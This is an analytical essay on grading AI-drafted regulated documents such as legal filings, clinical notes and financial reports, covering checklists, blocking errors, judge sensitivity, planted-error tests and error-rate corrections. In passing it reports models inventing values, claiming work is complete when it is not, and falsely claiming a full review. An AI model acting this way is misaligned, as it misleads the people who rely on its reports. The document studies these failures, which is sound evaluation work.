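A three-level checklist is a compromise between a five-point scale and a yes or no. *W-RAG* (Dhulipala, Ombase and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test a retrieval method for company documents such as policies and due diligence reports. Ordinary retrieval ranks passages from all collections together, so passages from a large collection can displace those from a small but necessary one. The method gives each collection its own share of the prompt.

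GPT-4.1 wrote documents from 100 detailed briefs. Practitioners helped draw up a checklist of about 12 requirements for each type of document. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each requirement 0 (not satisfied), 1 (partly satisfied) or 2 (fully satisfied), for a maximum of 24. The average score over 16 combinations of document type and industry was 32.5% with ordinary retrieval and 68.0% with W-RAG.

The middle mark is useful for vague content, such as a policy that mentions staff training without specifying any. But adding up the marks hides this distinction. A document with 12 vague items scores 12 out of 24, the same as one with six complete items and six missing ones.

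The judge received the brief, the draft and the checklist, but not the passages the draft was based on, so it could give full marks to a detailed escalation procedure that GPT-4.1 had made up. Dhulipala and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may not fully capture factual correctness. People who checked the judge's scores found them 91% accurate, but their instructions allowed only "yes" or "no" and counted insufficient coverage as "no". The 91% is therefore weak evidence that the judge used the middle mark correctly.

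Content can be present and still be wrong much of the time. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, tested 11 models on 11 professional tasks, including clinical notes and statements of fact for legal cases. For each checklist item, a language model extracted the relevant content from the draft and from an expert's reference document, and GPT-4o compared the two. The comparison gave two shares:

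- Precision is the share of items for which the reference contains everything in the draft.
- Recall is the share of items for which the draft contains everything in the reference.

The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The models wrote something relevant for over 67% of the required items, but the best model's average F1 was 26.8%, so much of the content was wrong or incomplete. These models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are too old for the figures to describe current ones, but the gap between the two results is a good reason to score presence and correctness separately.

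### Deductions and weights

A grader can also deduct points for harmful errors, as in *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal practice. In its consultation task, a model reads a client's muddled story and asks questions about what is missing. A question earns three points if it concerns a decisive fact, two for an important fact and one for a detail. The grader deducts one or two points for a minor fault and three to six for a moderate one. The model loses all its points for the worst faults, such as suggesting that the client backdate a contract or treating speculation as fact when information is insufficient, which is close to inventing a value.

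Deductions would separate the two 40-item drafts. Suppose a right entry earns one point, a wrong value costs one and an invention costs three. The result then depends on the penalty for an omission:

| Penalty for each omission | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 29 |
| 2 | 14 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 |

Draft B is well ahead if omissions carry no penalty beyond the lost point, and Draft A wins if they are penalized as heavily as inventions. The drafts alone can't show which row is right, because the weights have to reflect how much harm each kind of error does to the people who use the document. That harm differs between a drug application and a bank report. If the weights aren't based on it, the weighted total can look like a measurement when it reflects an arbitrary choice.

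The safety data sheet study combines accuracy, speed and cost in one score, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Speed and cost matter when a company chooses a model, but a fast answer does not make up for a wrong first-aid instruction. The study also rescales each measure between the best and worst set-ups tested, so adding a very slow model could change the gaps between the other models' scores.

### Summed scores and blocking errors

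In all the totals so far, success on one item can make up for failure on another. The W-RAG paper's sample checklist for a policy has items weighted from one to three points, for a total of 25. Specifying the clinical or legal standards is worth three points, so a policy that left them out but was otherwise perfect would score 88%.

PLawBench's 40 drafting tasks show why this matters. A model receives a client's disorganised account, on average about 2,600 characters long, and drafts a statement of claim or a defence. Experts wrote about 900 rubric items for these tasks, and a model's score is its share of the available points:

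scoring rate = Σ sᵢ / Σ mᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score on item i and mᵢ is the maximum for that item. GPT-5 scored 68.5%, Gemini 3 Pro 66.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.3%. The paper reports 68.6% for GPT-5.2, but the model's scores for claims and defences average only 60.8%. Gemini 3 Pro was also the judge, and its scores on drafting had a correlation of 0.715 with expert scores.

Most models did worse on statements of claim than on defences. Shi and colleagues attribute this to "blind compliance", in which a model follows the client's instruction to sue even though the client has no right to bring the case or has chosen the wrong court. Either mistake could defeat an otherwise well-written claim. If the client's right to sue were worth five points out of 100, a claim with no chance of success could still score 95%. The scoring rates measure the share of points earned, so the share of documents that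 a lawyer could file may be much lower.

A pass-or-fail rule prevents this. Before grading, the experts mark the items on which any mistake would be a blocking error, and a draft passes only if it gets all of them right. In the 40-item example, Draft A fails if any invented value is a blocking error. Draft B may pass if its wrong or missing values are all minor, but it fails if one of them is the name of the filing institution. Neither the total of 31 nor the omission rate shows which values are wrong or missing.

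Pass-or-fail scoring has a weakness when documents are long. If a draft has 20 blocking items and a model gets each right with probability p, independently of the others, the draft passes with probability p²⁰.

| Blocking items right (%) | Drafts that pass (%) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.004 |
| 80 | 1.2 |
| 90 | 12 |
| 95 | 36 |
| 99 | 82 |

Nearly every draft would fail whether a model got 60% or 80% of the items right, so a developer would see almost no benefit from that improvement. Going from 95% to 99%, however, would more than double the pass rate. Pass rates are also sensitive to grading mistakes, since a grader who wrongly fails one item in a hundred would reject about 18% of sound drafts.

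The experts must also name each blocking item. If the rubric for AutoIND, the drug-application tool, had marked dose-formulation analysis as blocking, its evaluators could not have overlooked the missing analysis when they added up the results.

A signatory deciding whether to file a draft should first check whether it passes. If it fails, the list of errors shows what to repair. Over many drafts, the separate rates show a developer what to improve. A summed score is most useful for tracking a model that still fails nearly everything, provided nobody treats a high total as permission to file.

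## Whether graders can see the errors

A measured error rate depends on the grader as well as the drafter. Suppose a model leaves out 20% of required items and invents values for 10% of gaps. A grader that catches 30% of the omissions and 90% of the inventions, with no false alarms, will report an omission rate of 6% and an invention rate of 9%. The omission rate then appears lower than the invention rate, although it is actually twice as high.

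Sensitivity is the share of real errors of a given kind that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of correct items that it does not flag. Most of the evidence on both comes from medical notes and contracts, and it shows that sensitivity can differ greatly between kinds of error.

### Added facts and missing facts

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues tested model judges on clinical notes of the kind that AI software now drafts from recordings of consultations. A judge compares the note with the transcript, much as a grader compares a regulated document with its source record. Fox works at Composo, a company that uses one of the tested judges in its own evaluations.

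The researchers first considered using doctors' notes from public datasets as the correct answers. They had language models audit 98 of these notes, and every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript, according to the audit. They therefore listed the facts in each transcript and repaired the notes to match. They then made 495 pairs, each with a repaired note and a copy of it with one planted error. The error was a missing fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

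A judge scored the two notes separately, and the researchers calculated its paired discrimination:

D = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + ½ × share of ties

A judge that guesses gets a D of 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. If the flawed note scores lower in 40 of 100 pairs, ties in 50 and scores higher in 10, D is 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65, because each tie counts as half.

The eight judge designs differed in three ways. Some judges checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether the note left out anything important. Some answered yes or no, and others gave a score from 0 to 10. Each design ran the judge either once or eight times. The table shows four of the designs.

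| Judge design | D, added or altered facts | D, missing facts | Notes with an omission flagged (%) | Complete notes flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Support only, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3 | 32.1 |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3 | 6.5 |

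Across the eight designs, D ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. The last two columns matter more in practice, because a grader has no perfect copy to compare against. The design that flagged 42.3% of notes with omissions also flagged nearly a third of the complete ones.

According to Fox and colleagues, missing facts are harder to detect than added ones because they leave no sentence in the note for the judge to compare with the transcript. All eight designs used the same GPT model without extended reasoning. When the researchers gave two of the prompts to Gemini 3.1 Pro, it detected more errors of both kinds, but the gap remained (with the better prompt, 0.96 for added facts and 0.68 for missing ones).

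### Checking a list of facts

Changing the instructions made little difference. The prompt for Composo's judge said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that statement did not help, and adding an instruction to report significant omissions raised detection only from 13.1% to 25.6% of notes with omissions. With all three prompts, the judge flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

Two methods worked better. Both list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The first uses a series of calls to extract the facts, grade their importance and check each one separately, and it flags the note if any critical fact is missing. It caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and flagged 2.7% of complete ones. The second does the whole check in a single call that lets the model reason. It caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and flagged 6.2% of complete ones, at about a tenth of the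 cost, but it returns only a score and doesn't name the missing fact.

How the software combined the verdicts also mattered. On a smaller set of notes, the critical-fact rule caught 20.6% of omissions. Averaging the same verdicts into a coverage score caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. A summed score hides blocking errors for the same reason.

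When a note gave a fact twice and the researchers removed only the main statement, the first method caught none of the 57 omissions and the second caught four. A doctor who reads the whole note may still find the fact, so the harm is often small. But a regulated document may have to state a toxicity finding in a particular section even if the introduction mentions it, so a grader should check each section against its own list of required facts.

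The first method's coverage score had a D of only 0.66 for added or altered facts, since an invented fact doesn't reduce coverage.

### Errors that the rubric does not mention

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li et al., 2026) reports the corresponding weakness in rubrics, which are also lists. A model that had not seen the rubrics planted one error in a copy of each model-written answer to a medical question. The errors came from 13 types, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or a fabricated study. A model judge then scored the original and altered answers with the rubrics of three medical benchmarks.

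The most common result was a tie. The paired measure, D, was only 0.599 on HealthBench, the benchmark whose rubrics did best. The original answer won a majority of pairs for just three of the 13 error types. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold dose error received essentially the same score as the safe one.

Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error could change diagnosis or management. They agreed strongly about wrong doses and thresholds, which were among the errors the rubrics missed most often.

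Judges in the study of clinical notes detected added and altered facts well, but they had a different task. Fox and colleagues' judges compared everything in the note with a transcript, whereas Farrow and colleagues' judges checked only the listed criteria and had no source record. Scoring a regulated document requires both methods. Graders that compare a draft with its source find wrong content but tend to overlook gaps, which a list of criteria can help them find. Graders that use only the list tend to overlook wrong content that no criterion covers.

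Adding criteria helps only if they name the right facts. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each type of planted error, judges caught 90.6% of the fabricated evidence, but they also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially recent ones. Searching for evidence on each claim also partly helped. Among 380 pairs that had tied, the search method selected the planted error for checking in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, but some of those claims may have been wrong, since nobody had verified the originals.

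### Contracts and compliance

Judges also miss errors that are visible on the page. Before the parties sign a contract, lawyers "scrub" it for misused defined terms, wrong cross-references and inconsistent language. *ContractScrub* tests this task with contracts that experienced lawyers wrote for the purpose. According to *Thomson* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, it has 3,014 items in 44 contracts and nine categories of error. The main score is macro-average recall, the share of errors found in each category averaged across all nine, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

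Only one frontier model scored above 0.60. In an abstract from August 2026, only one reached 0.75, so the best result may have improved. Even at 0.75, a model misses a quarter of the errors in an average category. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2026), which planted ten kinds of flaw in contracts, found that models often miss subtle errors and struggle even more to explain the legal problem.

Results look better when the judge gives one overall opinion. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested this using the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be assessed before they go on sale. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems, and was told to make some of them breach a particular article of the Act. Three legal experts and ten models rated each excerpt's compliance from 1 to 5.

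AIReg-Bench compared each model with the median expert, using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Scores ranged from 0.624 for o3 mini to 0.863 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's ratings differed from the median by 0.46 points on average, somewhat less than the judges' ratings differed from the experts' in DraftNEPABench. The AIReg-Bench result is also more informative, because its ratings covered the whole scale, so a grader could not get close by always giving the same answer.

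A grader can rank documents in much the same order as experts and still be too lenient. o3 mini rated 54.2% of excerpts higher than the median expert did and only 1.7% lower. A team that used its ratings to decide which documents pass would accept too many faulty ones. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its leniency but worsened its results on the other three measures.

The experts also disagreed with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.651. Much of the disagreement came from one strict and one generous expert, and alpha would have been 0.786 without them. One excerpt about credit scoring received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. The median of three experts' ratings is a more stable standard than one expert's rating, but a model with a high kappa against that median may still be unable to list what is wrong with a document.

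### Human reviewers

People miss errors too, though apparently in a different pattern. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical information service, they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to correct the errors adequately. Three quarters of the physicians still considered the drafts safe.

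Fox and colleagues note that these physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, finding roughly a quarter to a third of each. In another study they cite, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In a third study, radiologists had the easier task of finding missing words and found between 42% and 92% of them. These studies used different texts, so they do not establish whether a person or a model judge would do better on the same draft.

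Human review can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a survey of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to identify.

Tired reviewers probably do worse, but these figures do not measure how much worse. A grading team can find out by spreading planted errors through the working day and comparing the share caught in the first and last hours.

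Surveys of compliance teams give weaker evidence about the value of review. In *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (2026), Hodge reports that teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine. This is a correlation, and teams that skip checks may also be short of staff or careless in other ways. The fines may also be unrelated to AI. A survey's sponsor matters too, since a company that sells checking software would benefit from such a finding.

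### Planting errors to test the grader

A team can measure its own grader by planting errors in drafts that experts have already checked against the source record. The grader receives these drafts mixed with untouched ones and does not know which are which. For the report on Dana Reyes, the team could start from a correct narrative and make one change in each copy:

| Kind of error | Planted change |
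|---|---|
| Invented value | Add that she is a caterer |
| Misstated source | Change the second deposit from $9,400 to $9,900 |
| Omission | Delete the attempted deposit on 14 May |
| Misapplied rule | Claim that the amounts alone prove evasion |
| Faulty form | Type "UNKNOWN" for her telephone number |
| False completion | Add a message that the work is complete to a draft with a blocking error |

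A grader's sensitivity to a kind of error is the share of planted errors of that kind that it flags. Its specificity is the share of correct items that it leaves unflagged. The correct items should include some gaps that the draft properly marks, to check that the grader does not mistake them for omissions.

The flagged items in ordinary drafts include real errors that the grader caught and correct items that it flagged by mistake:

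observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Here "observed" is the share of items flagged and "true" is the share that really contain the error. Solving for the true rate gives:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction to model judges and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way.

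If a grader flags 15% of items and has a specificity of 0.9, the drafter's true error rate depends on the grader's sensitivity. If the sensitivity is 0.6, the true rate is 0.05 / 0.5, or 10%. In 1,000 items with 100 errors, this grader would catch 60 of the errors and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 correct items, which makes 150 flags. If the sensitivity is 0.9, the true rate is 0.05 / 0.8, or 6.25%. In both cases, most of the flags are false alarms.

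### When the correction becomes unstable

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is close to zero when a grader flags good and bad drafts almost equally often. The correction then becomes unstable, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). The clinical-note judge in the last row of the first table flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of complete ones, so the divisor is only 0.018. If it flagged 7% of a new batch, the formula would estimate that 28% of the notes had omissions. If it flagged 8%, the estimate would be 83%, and at 6% it would be negative.

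A better grader can also give an unstable estimate if the team tests it on too few items. In the example with a sensitivity of 0.6, suppose the specificity of 0.9 came from a test in which the grader left 90 of 100 correct items unflagged. The 95% confidence interval for the specificity runs from about 0.83 to 0.94, which allows a true error rate from zero to about 17%. With 1,000 correct items, the range for the error rate narrows to roughly 6% to 13%. Uncertainty about the sensitivity would widen both error-rate ranges. When errors are rare, the team should therefore test the grader on plenty of correct items as well as planted errors.

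### Planted and natural errors

Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Changing a finished document can leave an awkward sentence or a contradiction behind, while a drafter's own errors usually fit the surrounding text. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 55 of 126 attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact remained somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A team that skips such checks can overestimate its grader's sensitivity if an awkward gap makes the omission easier to catch, or underestimate it if the fact remains elsewhere and the grader is marked wrong for not reporting an omission. Planted errors also tend to be ones the team has already thought of.

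Fox and colleagues' best judge design had a D of 0.939 on their planted additions and alterations but 0.827 on physician-labelled errors from a separate dataset. The comparison is imperfect because the second dataset had no transcripts. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which describes a model for Japanese law, reports a similar problem in contract review. Its developers planted one-sided terms in 322 sound clauses to train the model, but the skill of spotting them did not transfer to checklists based on official commentary.

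Natural errors can also make a grader flag more drafts than planted errors do, because real drafts often have several faults at once. Fox and colleagues ran the critical-fact method on 261 notes from commercial products. It flagged 51.7% of the 87 notes with a verified omission, compared with 24.6% in the planted test, but its false-alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 22.4%. It flagged 84 notes overall, or 32.2%. Correcting that figure with the rates from the planted test gives an impossible estimate that about 135% of the notes had omissions, while the verified share was one third.

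A team should therefore also have people label a random sample of real drafts. An alternative correction, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes, starts from those labels:

true = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in other drafts − judge's rate in sample)

The researcher chooses λ to reduce the estimate's uncertainty. Suppose λ = 1, people find errors in 12% of the sampled drafts, and the judge flags 16% of those drafts and 15% of the others. The estimate is then 12% + (15% − 16%) = 11%.

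Labelling real drafts also matters when a team tests a second model. Reusing the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the first model's drafts assumes that the judge detects both models' errors equally well. If the second model's errors are subtler, the correction will make that model look better than it is. Human labels can also be wrong, and reviewers who read without a list may miss half the omissions or more. The people who label the sample should check each item on the requirement list with the source record open.

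## Comparing models by the errors they make

When a bank scores two models on the same reports, it gets separate rates of inventions, wrong values, omissions and false completions for each model. These rates are the model's error profile on that task. The bank can sensibly use the profiles to choose a model for its next task only if they carry over from one kind of document to another.

### The same failures across legal work

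In June 2026, *Parthenon Law* reported 12,510 runs on Harvey LAB, a benchmark of 1,251 legal matters in 24 practice areas. For each matter, an agent reads the source files (median seven) and writes a document such as a memo. A model judge then checks the document against a rubric (median 57 criteria). Software sorted the failed criteria into ten classes by searching for keywords in each criterion's title and the judge's reasons.

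The table covers GPT-5.5 in Codex. The last two columns give failures as a percentage of all criteria, before and after the researchers added their own framework, Parthenon.

| Class of error | Share of failures (%) | Codex alone (%) | With Parthenon (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts or entities | 23.1 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Numbers and dates | 16.5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Use of legal rules | 9.6 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
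| Form of the document | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Coverage of sources and issues | 6.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Materiality (how much a point matters) | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Source grounding | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Remedial action | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Synthesis across documents | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Other | 24.5 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Total | 100 | 20.2 | 10.1 |

The first five classes account for 64% of the 15,171 failures. In one of these failures, the agent opened all seven documents about a loan but left out the formula for the profit measure in the loan's covenants. A further quarter of the failures matched no keyword.

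GPT-5.5 failed 11% of the criteria in energy law and 30% in work for start-ups and venture capital, yet the same five classes of error dominated in all 24 practice areas. The sorting method may have made this profile look more stable than it was. A failed criterion about a deadline is likely to count as a date error whatever went wrong, so similar rubrics will produce similar mixes of errors. The classes also don't separate missing amounts from wrong ones, and none covers invented values, so they can't distinguish a model that guesses from one that leaves gaps.

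Parthenon keeps the same models but adds a written procedure for each matter and 14 software tools, one of which looks up each figure from the draft in the source files. It also runs checks before releasing the document.

| Model and harness | Failed criteria, before (%) | After (%) | Matters with no failures, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, Codex | 31.8 | 18.0 | 14 | 42 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 20.2 | 10.1 | 47 | 137 |
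| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 28.4 | 22.2 | 14 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 17.2 | 9.8 | 148 | 150 |

The new framework halved GPT-5.5's failures and cut Haiku's by about a fifth. It also changed the mix of errors. GPT-5.5's errors of form fell by about two thirds and its missing facts by 43%. Haiku's coverage failures rose from 1.4% to 1.6% of criteria, and its unclassified failures from 4.3% to 6.1%.

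These gains may not carry over to new work. Parthenon has one procedure for each of 1,251 matters, and the software chooses the procedure by the matter's task number. The developers removed case facts and rubric wording from the procedures but did not measure the gain on a matter that had no procedure of its own.

### How stronger and weaker agents go wrong

In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) found a clearer difference between groups of models. Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, was new in October 2026 and has 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial spreadsheet from scratch. They tested 20 agents, each a model in a particular harness, and the best passed 16% of the tasks. They then looked for the cause of each wrong answer.

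| Cause | Share of wrong attempts (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44 | The agent pays the full monthly salary twice a month |
| Lack of professional judgment | 28 | The agent repays debt only from cash while a credit line stays unused |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15 | The agent leaves every answer cell blank |
| Implementation error | 11 | The agent models 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
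| Missing sense check | 2 | The agent lets the share of customers using a product pass 100% |

Misreading and poor judgment caused 85% of the wrong attempts by the 12 Claude and GPT agents, which Poeltl and colleagues call frontier agents. Errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet caused 13%. For the eight agents based on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen, the figures were 52% and 47%.

These are shares of each group's failures, so 85% does not mean that frontier agents misread more often. Suppose a strong agent gets 40 of 100 tasks wrong and a weaker one gets 65 wrong. With the shares above, each would have about 34 failures from misreading or poor judgment, but building or delivery would account for only five of the strong agent's failures and 31 of the weaker one's. Poeltl and colleagues also find that stronger agents make far fewer building errors but no fewer misreadings. Each failed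 attempt appears to be assigned a single cause, so a blank workbook can also hide a misreading that would have shown up if the agent had finished.

*WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual test of agents, found a similar split. Wrong output was the largest category of failure for stronger models, while the smallest models most often ran out of steps. A company that moves to a stronger model should therefore expect fewer blank or broken files. Most of the remaining errors will be in documents that look finished, so a drop in obvious failures is not a good reason to reduce review.

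### Traits of a model or of a combination

Some habits seem to come from the model itself. In all three commercial harnesses, Claude Fable 5.1 labelled figures as "rounded to" a given precision when it had changed only how they were displayed. Claude Opus 5 described its rounding correctly in two of the same harnesses. GPT-6 Astra never gave its key inputs names in either of its harnesses. In *Agentic Performance at the Edge* (2026), wrong answers made up 89% to 91% of Qwen models' failures in two domains. Smyth and colleagues' results on false claims of a full review also differed by model, but most of those models ran in their makers' own harnesses, which may explain part of the difference.

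The strongest support for this view is *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment that ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each in two harnesses. The gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. Wrong facts and faulty algorithms were among the leading models' most common failures in either harness.

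Other results suggest that an error profile depends on the model, prompt, harness and task together. GPT-6 Astra restricted what users could type into key cells when it worked in Codex, but switched the warnings off in ChatGPT Work. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the required format once in a light harness and ten times in a more elaborate one, according to *It's Not the Capability* (2026). GPT-5.5 invented almost no reactions until Usman made the fields of a form compulsory, and then it invented one every time. The task also matters. On one MBABench-2.0 question, seven agents made the same misreading and reported a balance of 933.6 million instead of the requested movement of 26.4 million.

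Which model performs better can depend on the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks, and in six of nine comparisons, changing the harness reversed which of two models scored higher. This is compatible with the Harbor result, because Shi, Lin and colleagues tested models ranging from the very small to the most capable, whereas the programming study chose three with similar scores. A company usually chooses between models of similar ability, and for these the harness can matter as much as the model.

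The legal results show the same pattern. Missing facts made up 23% of GPT-5.5's failures and 22% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, and numbers and dates made up 16% for both, although the models came from different companies and ran in different harnesses. For GPT-5.4-mini, numbers and dates made up 24% of failures when it answered a prompt directly but 17% in Codex. Some of that change may come from the keyword sorting, since the unclassified share rose from 14% to 27%. Even so, changing the harness altered the mix of failures more than changing the company did.

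The second view fits this evidence better. A model can keep small habits of style from one product to another, but how often it invents or omits information depends heavily on the form, the harness and the record. A published profile should therefore name all three. Some weaknesses don't help in choosing a model because every candidate shares them. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), all four models coped with rewording but did badly when instructions conflicted or a question had an impossible premise.

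### Testing whether a profile is stable

A test of stability has to vary the model and the harness separately. *MedicalHarness* (2026) does this for scores on medical tasks by running every model in every harness several times. It divides the variation in scores (measured as sums of squares, SS) into parts for the model (M), the harness (H), the interaction between them (MH) and chance differences between runs. It then calculates:

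harness share = (SS_H + SS_MH) / SS_T

SS_T is the total variation. The same calculation works for an invention rate. Suppose two models have these rates in two harnesses, with no variation between runs:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Model Y | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The two models have equal averages, so SS_M is zero and the harness share is 100%. X invents half as often as Y in the first harness and 1.5 times as often in the second, but a buyer who saw only the averages would think the choice of model made no difference.

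The test also needs new tasks. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes an agent's failure and builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, data or output format. If a model called Dana Reyes a caterer because her occupation was missing, the sibling tasks could include a safety data sheet with no flash point and a drug study with no group size. Given at least three siblings, the method classifies an error as the agent's own behaviour if it recurs in at least two thirds of them, and as specific to the task if it recurs in none.

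That threshold is lenient because Huang and colleagues run each sibling up to three times and count it if the error recurs even once. An error with a 30% chance of recurring per run would recur at least once in three runs about 66% of the time. With three siblings, it would meet the threshold about 73% of the time. The method can show that an agent tends to make an error on different tasks, but not how often, which a signatory also needs to know.

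Prompt wording should vary too, since its effect is hard to predict. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), the choice among three prompting strategies contributed little to the variation in results, unlike the format in Usman's forms. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging over more items, prompts and runs reduces random error, but not the effect of using a single model, temperature setting (which controls randomness) or scoring method. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends that once a test has a reasonably varied set of models, researchers improve benchmarks, repeat tasks and test more combinations of model and harness before adding models that they can test only sparsely.

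In the last step, the researchers would rank the models by invention rate on, say, bank reports and safety data sheets, then check whether that ranking predicts the one on drug summaries. The legal and spreadsheet studies can't be used for this test because neither measures how often a model invents a value when the record has a gap.

### Matching the profile to the task

Even a stable profile does not say which model is better, because that depends on what each error costs. In the earlier example of a 40-item form, Draft A had two invented values, three wrong values and four omissions, while Draft B had none, two and seven. Multiplying each count by a cost and adding up the results gives a total for each draft:

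| Cost of an invention, a wrong value and an omission | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 20 and 5 | 180 | 75 |
| 5, 5 and 30 | 145 | 220 |

The harm from each error could be measured in minutes of work or any other unit. The first row might suit a bank whose software catches empty fields but passes false values on to investigators. The second might suit a drug company whose reviewers find invented figures quickly because they trace every figure to its study, but have no list of what the draft should contain.

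The cost of an error depends on the review as well as the error:

expected cost = share caught × cost of repair + share missed × cost of harm

Suppose an invention costs 5 to repair if a reviewer catches it and 500 if nobody does. If reviewers catch 90% of inventions, the expected cost of each one is 4.5 + 50, or about 55. If they catch 99%, it is about 10. An office that improves its review may therefore be better off with a different model.

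Repair time is easier to estimate than harm, because a team can time its corrections. Estimates of harm have to come from records of rejected filings, delays, amended reports and penalties, which are rare and vary greatly. Where there are few records, experts have to judge the harm. For MBABench-2.0, finance experts sorted the 129 criteria into four levels of importance, with base weights of 12, 5, 2 and 1. These weights reflect how much a fault impairs a spreadsheet, and no one has checked them against actual losses. A weighted total can also be misleading, since an agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would score around 50% on this benchmark.

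It helps to calculate how far a cost can move before the ranking changes. Draft A has two more inventions and one more wrong value than Draft B, and Draft B has three more omissions. Draft B is therefore cheaper whenever:

3 × cost of an omission < 2 × cost of an invention + cost of a wrong value

If the other costs in the first row stayed the same, the ranking would reverse only if an omission cost more than 40 instead of 5. In the second row, it would reverse only if an omission cost less than 5 instead of 30. Either ranking would therefore stay the same even if that one cost were badly wrong. The rankings are more sensitive to the error counts. In the second row, Draft B would win if it had four omissions instead of seven, and two drafts by the same model could easily differ by that much.

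Like other summed scores, a total cost can hide blocking errors. A team should therefore count drafts with blocking errors separately and use the total only for errors that someone has to repair one by one.

### How many drafts a comparison needs

When a test of n independent drafts finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n drafts pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit.

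| Drafts with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 |
| 30 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 |

Supporting a claim that a model fails in under 1% of drafts takes about 300 drafts with no failures, or about 475 with one failure. For inventions, only drafts whose source record has a gap count towards these totals.

These numbers hold only for a perfect grader. If the grader catches only 60% of failures, 300 drafts with no flagged failures are still compatible with a true failure rate of 1.7%. The team would need about 500 such drafts to establish the same limit on the failure rate as 300 would with a perfect grader.

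Most teams underestimate how many drafts they need to tell two models apart. If one model fails in 10% of drafts and the other in 5%, a team needs about 435 drafts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Giving both models the same cases usually reduces this number, because hard cases then affect both.

### Why items in one document are not independent

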